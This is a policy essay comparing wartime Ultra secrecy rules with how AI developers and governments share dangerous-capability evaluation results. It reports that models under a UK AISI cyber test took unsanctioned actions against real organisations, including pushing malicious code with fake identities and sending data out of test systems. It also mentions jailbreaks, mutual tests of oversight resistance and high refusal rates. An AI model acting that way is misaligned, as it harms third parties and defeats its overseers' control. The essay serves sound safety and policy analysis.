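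More often the Ultra officers used their knowledge to correct other people's mistakes. During the Normandy campaign a captured German pilot said that his unit was based near Essay. An American intelligence officer who was not cleared for Ultra knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay. The Ultra officer at the higher headquarters remembered from messages that German fighters were at Essay and that the Germans had ploughed up the field at Lessay. Headquarters advised the wing not to bomb Lessay and sent an aircraft to photograph the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed Essay, a second airfield known from Ultra and a third that nobody had heard of, and the Americans attacked all three the next day. The wing got correct advice without learning the main reason for it, which is how a sanitised notice ought to work.

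The French First Army had more difficulty with such notices. It fought under the American-led Sixth Army Group, but its officers were not allowed to know that Ultra existed and received only estimates that the Americans had based on it. These estimates put the German forces facing the French at about a quarter of French strength. The French believed the true figure was four times as high and protested indignantly for about six months, though they eventually came to trust the estimates. USCIB's reviewers decided that exclusion had not much handicapped the French, but they were judging their own side's decision, and six months was a long time to distrust intelligence during a campaign. An AI developer that received a competitor's warning without supporting evidence would have at least as much reason to doubt it.

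Some precautions outlived their purpose. Army headquarters had to receive Ultra on one-time pads, sheets of random key that each side uses once and destroys. The rule dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun a headquarters and captured a cipher machine. That danger had largely passed by the time the armies were in France, and army group headquarters used machines there even though they were sometimes as near the front as army headquarters, or nearer. The same number of operators could handle at least three times as many messages by machine, and bad weather garbled machine messages less than pad messages. Nobody changed the rule, so the commands that most needed speed kept the slower system.

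### Did the Germans find out?

USCIB's reviewers thought the late-war rules were sound, workable and adequate to protect the source while allowing the greatest possible use of it. The reviewers came from the agencies that had run the system, so they were assessing their own work. But they were right on the main point, that the source was protected, since Germany kept using Enigma until it surrendered.

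It is harder to find out how often people broke the rules. 3-US decided what to do about violations at American commands, but Hilles deliberately left that subject out of his history. The Ultra officers found good security fairly easy to achieve but perfect security impossible. Their hardest job was stopping commanders from acting on Ultra without cover, and daily reminders did not entirely work. The officers could check written summaries, but they could not listen to every order or conversation.

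The secret also came close to leaking through people outside the list of recipients. At the Sixth Army Group, the American Ultra officer suspected that a French major who worked nearby had a good idea of what went on in the locked room, and he attributed the major's silence to good manners. Earlier in the war, the British had disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents and given them to people who did not know the true source. Some of these readers threw the reports away because they distrusted spies. Others guessed the source and sometimes misused the material. GC&CS had no control over them, whereas indoctrinated readers had at least been told the rules along with the secret. The British had dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, though apparently for political reasons.

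The most famous American leak came before the 1943 agreement and concerned Japanese codes. In June 1942, after a reporter saw a secret message aboard a ship, the *Chicago Tribune* published a story showing that the US Navy had known the make-up of the Japanese fleet before the Battle of Midway. Japan seems not to have noticed the article.

USCIB's reviewers overstated the case when they said that the Germans never suspected the truth about their submarine losses and blamed new long-range detection devices. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had his ciphers investigated more than once, and each time the specialists assured him that the ciphers were safe. According to HistoryNet, Hitler had an intuition before the Ardennes offensive that someone had compromised German security. The Allies' cover stories helped to keep such suspicions vague, but so did the Germans' faith in their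 own cipher machine, which had nothing to do with the BRUSA rules.

The foreword to Benson's history dates public revelations of the secret from 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*, 29 years after the war in Europe ended.

### The two Soviet agents

The rules failed to keep the secret from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a British linguist who spied for Moscow, worked in Hut 3 in 1942 and 1943. He smuggled out decrypts, including some about the German air force on the Eastern Front before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. Britain was already giving the Soviets some of this intelligence in disguised form, but Cairncross gave them originals, which also revealed the source. Need-to-know restrictions could not have stopped him, because he had the right clearance and his job required the material.

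William Weisband, a Russian-speaking US Army linguist, did more damage. He had become a Soviet agent before he joined the Army, and in 1945 he was working on Russian messages at Arlington Hall. Colleagues asked for his help with the language, so he learned about work that was not his own. In 1946 he stood nearby while Meredith Gardner, the leading linguist on Soviet spy messages, worked out a message listing scientists on the American atomic bomb project. In 1948 the Soviet Union overhauled its ciphers, probably because of Weisband's warnings, and the Americans and the British lost most of the Russian traffic they had been reading.

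Britain had long feared leaks from a second codebreaking centre. Weisband's leak from Arlington Hall bore out that fear, though it exposed work on Russian ciphers rather than German ones. American investigators did not identify him until 1950. He served a year in prison for contempt of court, but prosecutors never charged him with spying, partly because a trial would have exposed more secrets.

Cairncross and Weisband spied for a foreign government. A disloyal employee at an AI company might instead want to help a competitor or get a better-paid job, but lists and labels would be no better at detecting him.

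### The Army, the Navy and the British between them

The US Army and Navy resemble rival AI developers more closely than Britain and the United States do. They did similar work, competed for people and credit, and often told the British more than they told each other. Benson describes the American services' "separate and often secret-from-each-other arrangements with British intelligence" as a theme of the whole war.

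Taylor learned about this rivalry in his first job under Clarke. According to Defense Media Network's *When Telford Taylor and U.S. Army G-2 Gained Access to Ultra*, the Army suspected after the battle of Savo Island in August 1942 that the Navy was concealing heavy losses, so Clarke had Taylor read every American and Japanese naval communiqué since the start of the war to work out which ships had sunk. Taylor later called it "a case of the Army snooping on the Navy".

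The Navy made its main agreement with GC&CS in October 1942 and told the Army little about it. When Friedman visited Bletchley Park in 1943, the Navy persuaded the British not to show him the equipment for German naval ciphers. In April 1945, a few weeks before Germany surrendered, Clarke complained that the Navy still refused to exchange its European Ultra and had let only one Army officer into the part of Bletchley Park that handled naval messages.

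The division also caused arguments over individual messages. In April 1944, 3-US sent Washington an item about German troubles in the Crimea. It came from a naval message but mattered to all the services, and at Churchill's request it went straight to President Roosevelt. Naval authorities then questioned whether 3-US had the right to pass on such information, since naval Ultra was supposed to reach Washington through the Admiralty and the US Navy. After several conferences the Navy dropped its objections. Hilles later regretted that 3-US had not represented the Navy as well.

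Benson gives three reasons why the Navy got on better with the British than the Army did. A single office could settle the Navy's codebreaking policy, the Navy had cooperated with the British since before the war, and it could meet most of its needs by itself. The last reason probably mattered a great deal, since the Army could not go ahead without British help.

Britain benefited from its position between the US Army and Navy because it learned from both. In April 1943 Taylor thought that British intelligence was playing one American organisation off against another. By 1945 this position had become uncomfortable. Taylor proposed that the Army and GC&CS write a joint history of Ultra, and the British wanted to include the Navy. The Navy complained that the Army had approached a foreign partner first, and the GC&CS representative in Washington told his director that he would understand if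 GC&CS preferred to stay out of an American quarrel. A government institute that tested models from several developers could find itself in the same position, with each developer trusting it but suspecting it of favouring the others.

The hub did not end the rivalry between the Army and the Navy. The two services improved relations themselves, through a joint committee in 1944 and then the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board, which negotiated with Travis for both in the autumn of 1945. Even in May 1945, when the Navy finally agreed to join the history project, its director of intelligence remarked that the Navy would gain less than the Army because it had worked with the British for longer.

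### Rules and wartime habits

The US Army and Navy withheld Ultra from each other even though they had the same enemy and the same president, so a common enemy was not enough to make them share information. The 1943 agreement did more for the Army, but only after Taylor had gone to Bletchley Park and argued over the details. Eisenhower's headquarters in Algiers already received Ultra before the agreement, which added a supply for Washington and a group of Americans who knew how the work was done.

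Much besides the BRUSA rules helped keep Ultra secret. Recipients of Ultra signed a form acknowledging the penalties for breaking the secrecy laws during or after the war, and wartime censorship made publication difficult. People who were not bound by the rules also kept quiet. French and Polish codebreakers who had worked on Enigma remained in France after it fell in 1940. The British had only the word of Gustave Bertrand, the head of the French group, that they would stay loyal, and USCIB's reviewers believed he had kept it.

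In September 1944 General Marshall learned that Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, knew that the United States had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages before Pearl Harbor. Dewey could have used this against Roosevelt. Marshall sent Clarke to Dewey with a letter explaining that the Allies still depended on such intelligence. Dewey was on no access list and had signed nothing, but he never mentioned the subject in the campaign.

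In peacetime, Herbert Yardley had described secret American codebreaking in a bestselling book. He had run the office that read Japan's diplomatic messages during the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. The government closed the office in 1929, and Yardley wrote the book when he was short of money. He had broken no law, so the government could not prosecute him. According to Defense Media Network, the British still remembered the book when Taylor and his companions arrived at Bletchley Park in 1943.

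## What do dangerous-capability results contain, and what harm could a leak do?

The BRUSA rules protected one central secret, the break into Enigma. An AI evaluation result is a collection of different materials with no central secret, and developers publish some of these materials on the day they release a model. Rules that treated the whole collection like Ultra would restrict a good deal that anyone can already read.

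The danger of a leak depends mostly on how much detail it contains. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. These categories sort results by subject, so a statement that a model can find flaws in web browsers comes under the same heading as a working attack on a particular browser, although only the attack would help a criminal.

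### Six layers

A result has about six layers of detail. The most public is the headline judgement, for example that a model has crossed its developer's threshold for cyberattacks. Scores support this judgement by recording the share of tasks the model completed, how long it took and what each success cost. The scores come from test questions or, in longer tests, from whole simulated environments. Each attempt leaves a transcript. Testers also write prompts and supporting software, called a harness, to get the best performance out of a model. The harness lets the model run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. Finally, some tests uncover something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown flaw in real software or a hazardous laboratory method.

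| Layer | Who could misuse it | What a rival could gain | How fast it goes stale | Normally published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | Almost nobody, though it tells thieves which model to go after | Sales material | When a stronger model comes out | Yes |
| Scores | Attackers choosing a model | A target to beat and a guide to its cost | Within months | Often |
| Test questions and environments | A developer that wants a flattering score | A chance to train for the test | At once if they leak, otherwise when models master them | In outline |
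| Transcripts | Attackers, if the model succeeded | Examples for training its own model | As fast as the methods in them | In extracts |
| Prompts and harness | Attackers who have only a weaker model | More capability from its own model | Within months, as models need less help | Sometimes |
| Real weakness or hazardous method | Anyone able to follow it | Warning of a flaw in its own product, or a way to embarrass a competitor | When users install a fix; in biology, perhaps never | Flaws usually after a fix, biological methods rarely |

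The harness, the software used to run the model, can be worth more than it looks. The American contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Anyone with that software could get a weaker model to do what had seemed to need the strongest one.

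Transcripts can contain material the testers did not expect. In July 2026 UK AISI ran models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In 10 of those runs the models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, counts 19 such actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project using fake identities. The institute believes nobody was harmed. A full transcript of one of these runs would identify the intended victims and record the attack.

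The same incident showed that a model under test can itself send files to outsiders, a kind of leak that Bletchley Park never had to consider. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team first noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. AISI published a technical report on the incident a week later, and on 1 October it described changes it had made to the security of its tests.

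### The UK AISI network test

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published a result at almost every level of detail. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately included for the model to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

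The headline judgement was that these results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The network test bears mainly on the second criterion.

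The scores were published in full. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Newspapers and websites can still mislead people with published scores. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the fastest run's time in the headline, which is about a third of the median.

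The institute also released a technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zorz could report from it how the network was divided, which protections it had and the models' objective, which was to take administrative control of the company's research systems. The testers gave the models only that objective. The paper also describes in broad terms how the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

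It is harder to tell what the institute held back. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, so the 12 runs together probably used about 900 million. A technical paper could print only a tiny fraction of that record. There is also a good reason to keep the exact steps private, because the simulated computers ran real Windows software with security updates from before September 2026, and a technique that worked on them might also work in an office that is slow to update.

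Some of the most useful published details concerned the test's limitations. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network. But the institute also called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve them. A government that received the score without these notes could easily overestimate or underestimate what the models can do.

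Publication may also have helped OpenAI's rivals. The institute expects to test other developers' models, and those developers can now read how the network works and prepare for it. The next version will differ at least in testing two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier, 32-step network attack, though only in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, which was beaten the first time anyone used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

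Scores in general go out of date at a similar pace. The institute measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could handle with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A score that took half a year to clear an approval committee would be out of date by the time it was shared.

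### Biology thresholds

In biology, readers have to rely more on the headline judgement, because the evidence behind it is riskier to publish. Anthropic uses two thresholds in its 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of either kind.

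Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Claude Opus 5 between those two thresholds, and did the same for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

The published judgement "CB-1 but not CB-2" is of very little use to a terrorist, and the people most likely to find it useful work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed these up. Such a programme could use the judgement to choose which model to try to steal or jailbreak. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all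 biology queries blocked, so leaking a reliable way around the block would be much more dangerous than leaking the judgement.

Leaked transcripts could do even more harm, because they would contain any working hazardous method the model produced during a test. That method would stay dangerous, since no one can remove people's vulnerability to an inhaled agent the way a software company can fix a flaw in days.

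Yet a second opinion is most needed when a judgement is close. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*. It pointed out that Anthropic depended on tests that need a lot of human work, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of had first appeared in a system card of 28 May 2026. Both points are fair when models change every few months, and MCNAIR could raise them only because Anthropic had described its tests.

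### HAWK, where the result was the weakness

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

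The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics to halve the key's effective length. Breaking the smallest version should have taken about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, but the attack reduced that to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are weaker than their designers believed but still impractical to break.

The layers of the HAWK result are hard to separate. Anthropic could have announced a score and withheld the method, but nobody can check a mathematical attack without seeing the mathematics, and a competent reader who has seen it can write the program. Anthropic therefore staggered the release. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the full paper with demonstration code on 28 July. No deployed product used HAWK, so the code endangered nobody. Even Leiden University, whose staff had helped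 design HAWK, reported the weakness openly in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

Anthropic released a second attack the same day, on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. This time it published the prompts and parts of the model's reasoning. At first the model answered that there was nothing to find. The researcher told it that models tend not to try such problems because they think them impossible, and the model then rewrote its harness to look for new ideas. This exchange does not seem to contain a trade secret. Checking the attack took longer than finding it. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

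Anthropic also asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people are using. It does not offer an answer, but says that finding one will need input from universities, government and industry. The order of events in the HAWK case would be little help, because a widely used cipher can take years to replace and people besides its designers would be at risk.

### Publish or withhold?

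The first argument for publication is that outside experts can check the results. The day after Anthropic's announcement, a cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), explained how much the two attacks differed in quality. In a closed scheme, that assessment would have depended on someone inviting the right expert.

Published details also help buyers when testers seem to disagree. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". UK AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The published test conditions partly explain the difference, since UK AISI gave the model a head start on a network that had no defenders and lacked one of the usual Windows protections.

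Publication also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A hospital or bank that reads about a new capability therefore has roughly that long before it faces attackers who have the capability without safeguards.

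The argument for secrecy is that attackers read the same reports. The institute's comparison puts the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of the open models. A criminal could use these findings to choose a model, but he could learn most of them by spending a few dollars on his own tests, whereas a hospital would have no reason to run the experiment. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for scores.

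The case for publishing is weaker for unfixed flaws. Irregular published GPT-6 Astra's scores. The model solved 86 of 226 tasks on Irregular's main test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and a modern mobile device, but Irregular described these only in general terms while it reported them to the people responsible.

Even a general description of a flaw can help others find it. A reader of Irregular's report learns that the latest version of some popular open-source database had a serious flaw when the company tested it. Finding the flaw from that clue might once have taken an expert months, but a capable model can search with much less effort. In the case of HAWK, mathematicians already knew that a suitable symmetry would open the scheme to attack, but not whether anyone could find one. Others would have known where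 to look from a bare announcement that somebody had succeeded.

The harm from leaking prompts and harnesses is harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra needed only an objective, so hiding clever prompts protects less as the best models improve. But a good harness would most help attackers using weaker open-weight models, which no developer can monitor or switch off.

### Which layers resemble Ultra?

Unpublished test questions, like Ultra, lose their value if exposed. Once a developer has trained a model on them, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers, and the testers may not notice. Testers also risk exposing the questions when they run them on a company's servers, because the company could record them.

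To an attacker, an unfixed software flaw is like Ultra because it stops working once the owner repairs it. The tester, however, normally wants the repair. GC&CS needed the Germans to keep trusting Enigma until the war ended, while Irregular needs secrecy only until the database's users have installed a fix. The closest parallel to Ultra would be a break in a cipher that people still use. A government that received the result early might prefer to read other countries' messages rather than warn everyone to change the cipher, and it would then want the break kept secret for years.

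Exposure would have ended Ultra's usefulness, but a leaked hazardous biological method would remain useful to anyone able to follow it and could not be recalled. It therefore needs tighter control than BRUSA's rules, which let even a general's staff receive the decrypts. Few people outside the test team would need the method, because a developer can strengthen its safeguards, and a government can restrict a model, using the evaluators' judgement and a description of the gap in safeguards.

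Headline judgements and most scores have little in common with Ultra, because they are useful when widely shared and go out of date within months. Any decrypt could reveal that Enigma had been broken, but a score of 86 out of 226 does not reveal the flaw in the database, so different rules can apply to the score and the flaw.

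## Who sees these results now?

Anyone can read a system card, but developers share unpublished material, such as full transcripts and details of unfixed flaws, through only a few channels. Most of these run from one developer to one government. The table lists the main channels as of December 2026. In a reciprocal channel, each party gives and receives results. In a one-way channel, the developer sends results to an outside body, which may send back comments on that developer's own model.

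| Channel | Basis | Voluntary? | Direction | Does one developer's result reach another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Agreement among member companies | Yes | Reciprocal | Jailbreaks and other weaknesses do; capability results may |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | Arrangement between the two | Yes | Reciprocal | Yes, and both companies then published |
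| CAISI | Separate agreement with each developer | Yes | One-way, with feedback | No published provision for it |
| US nuclear weapons agency | Partnership with Anthropic | Yes | One-way, with feedback | Only a method |
| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order | Officially | One-way, with feedback | Possibly, "as appropriate" |
| UK AISI | Non-binding agreements | Yes | One-way, with feedback | Only what the institute publishes |
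| EU AI Act | Law | No | One-way | No |
| California and New York laws | Law | No | One-way | Only published summaries |
| White House accord | Signed pledge | Yes | One-way, to auditors and directors | No |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum has been responsible for arranging secure exchanges among companies and governments since it started in July 2023. At first it worked on a small scale. When Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), the Forum made sure researchers at other member companies heard about them.

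According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed the March 2025 agreement, which is voluntary and open only to members. It followed a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three categories of information. The first, vulnerabilities, includes jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second, threats, includes attempts to steal or manipulate a model and clues to who is behind them. Dangerous-capability results fall under the third, "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act on its own.

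The agreement also limits what recipients do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. For instance, a company may use what it learns to strengthen its safeguards, design safety tests, or generate training data to close a known safety gap.

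This rule restricts what recipients do with the information, as did the British–American military agreement of 1948. The BRUSA partners' commercial ban of 1946 instead excluded competitors. Restrictions on use are hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns from a safety exchange how a rival gets more out of its model will still know it when she returns to product work.

What the companies have shared with each other is much less clear. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared the covered information". The examples it gives are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None is a capability result, although the phrase taken literally includes all three categories. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets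 for dual-use prompts, requests that could come from an honest scientist or from someone planning harm. Three months after that report, the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no example.

The Forum was reporting on its own scheme and had good reason to make it sound successful. On this evidence, members have shared jailbreaks. They are also allowed to share capability results, but it is unclear whether they have. Self-interest would explain the difference. A company that hears of a jailbreak can test its own model for the same weakness right away, but if it hears that a rival's model can break into a well-defended network, it mostly learns how far behind it is.

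In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share signs of distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). They were mainly worried about Chinese companies copying their models without permission. This exchange protects the companies' revenue as well as their security, so it is weak evidence that they would share results that only make the public safer.

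As of May 2026, the companies taking part were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum wants to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers. It has set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Governments are still outside the scheme, and in May the Forum was only exploring how to include them.

### The companies that tested each other

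The clearest case of one developer's results reaching another happened outside the Forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

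Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

The exercise is a limited precedent for sharing dangerous-capability results. It mostly tested how the models tended to behave, such as whether they would flatter users or resist oversight, and neither company set out to measure whether the other's model had crossed a weapons threshold. All the models were already on sale, so neither company had to show a rival an unreleased product. The companies used each other's models remotely and did not exchange staff, so neither had anyone in the position of Telford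 Taylor at Bletchley Park, who could see what his hosts were producing and argue for more of it.

Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of use, but it let OpenAI keep access for safety tests. The two companies could evidently continue a safety exchange during a commercial dispute, at least for models that anyone could buy access to.

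### CAISI and the nuclear weapons agency

CAISI tests models under separate agreements with each developer. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

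A developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, often with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what it can do. Officials from other parts of the government may take part, and the tests can take place in classified facilities. These officials give their views through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes from national security specialists at several agencies. The developer can use the findings to improve its model but does not have to.

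The public knows little about the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. It is also unclear how widely the government shares results internally. NIST's announcement mentions only "evaluators from across government". It does not give the departments or rough headcounts, which the BRUSA partners gave each other from 1946.

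CAISI is in the position GC&CS held between the US Army and Navy, because it has inside access to five competing companies. If its testers found a trick that got past one model's safeguards, they would want to try it on the other four companies' models. They could then send each affected company a useful, sanitised warning about its own model without revealing whose had failed first. It is unclear from NIST's public description whether the agreements allow this.

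Nuclear weapons raise a different problem because the correct answers are secret. A company without access to classified weapons data cannot judge whether its model has described a workable design. So in 2024 Anthropic began letting the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, test Claude in a classified setting.

In 2025 NNSA and Anthropic then built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of unclassified warning signs without revealing the secrets that made them worrying. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations to develop and test the filter, which sorted 96% of these conversations correctly in early trials. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. Rivals could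 therefore learn the approach while the results of the classified tests stayed with the government.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Its rules for frontier models cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not apply to a model whose only alarming capabilities were in biology.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, aiming to improve the security of critical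 infrastructure such as power and water. The partners may get the model well before any public release.

The order attaches conditions to the government's access that are meant to keep the material confidential and secure, guard against disloyal insiders, protect the developer's intellectual property, and limit what officials do with what they learn. The BRUSA regulations addressed many of the same concerns. The detailed terms belong in a framework, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed on time. The White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). So outsiders could not check how strict the terms were, or whether they prevented a developer from showing its model to a foreign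 government.

The benchmark is secret too, so a developer cannot work out whether its model is covered. Section 3(a) addresses this by directing the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The drafters probably mainly meant each company to learn about its own model. But the wording does not restrict an assessment to the company that built the model, and a broad reading would let the NSA show Google an assessment of an OpenAI model. This clause is the closest the order comes to BRUSA-style sharing among rivals, but it gives nobody a right to receive anything, and the unpublished confidentiality terms may rule out such sharing.

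The order makes the NSA director responsible for "such a determination", after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that one official would set the standard and then apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none exist.

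The first proposal would sacrifice little secrecy, because these centres already work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings and suitable staff. They would provide a second review inside the compartment.

Section 3(c) rules out reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service therefore sees a possible gap if a major developer declines to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Congressional Research Service's account lends some support to that view, as it mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may find it hard to refuse a request for early access.

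The service also warns that if federal systems hold sensitive details of many companies' models, they become an attractive target for thieves, a concern the British of 1943 would have recognised. It expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own attacks on their safeguards.

The order treats software flaws separately. It called for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would avoid duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm the flaws they find and get patches to the people who need them. A small-town water company could install a patch without learning which model had found the flaw. The clearinghouse is the only channel designed to turn a dangerous finding into an instruction that people without security clearances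 can follow. In July the Congressional Research Service could not tell who would pay for it, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

### UK AISI

UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' consent. The British government's memoranda on cooperation with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are non-binding. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could decline to take part next time.

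The developer lets the institute test a model, often before release and sometimes with its safeguards off. The institute tells the developer what it found, then decides what is safe to publish. Rivals see only the published results, at the same time as everyone else. For example, Anthropic could read how OpenAI's two Astra models had beaten the Zero Energy network, but it had no special right to the transcripts.

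The institute has also shared results with its American counterpart. In late 2024 the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. This looks like BRUSA in that British and American specialists worked on the same material, but the exchange was between governments. The developers supplied the models and were not part of it. The two governments have since had to settle whose testers see a new model first.

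### Reports required by law

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, test the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office can ask for a developer's evaluation results and run its own tests. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

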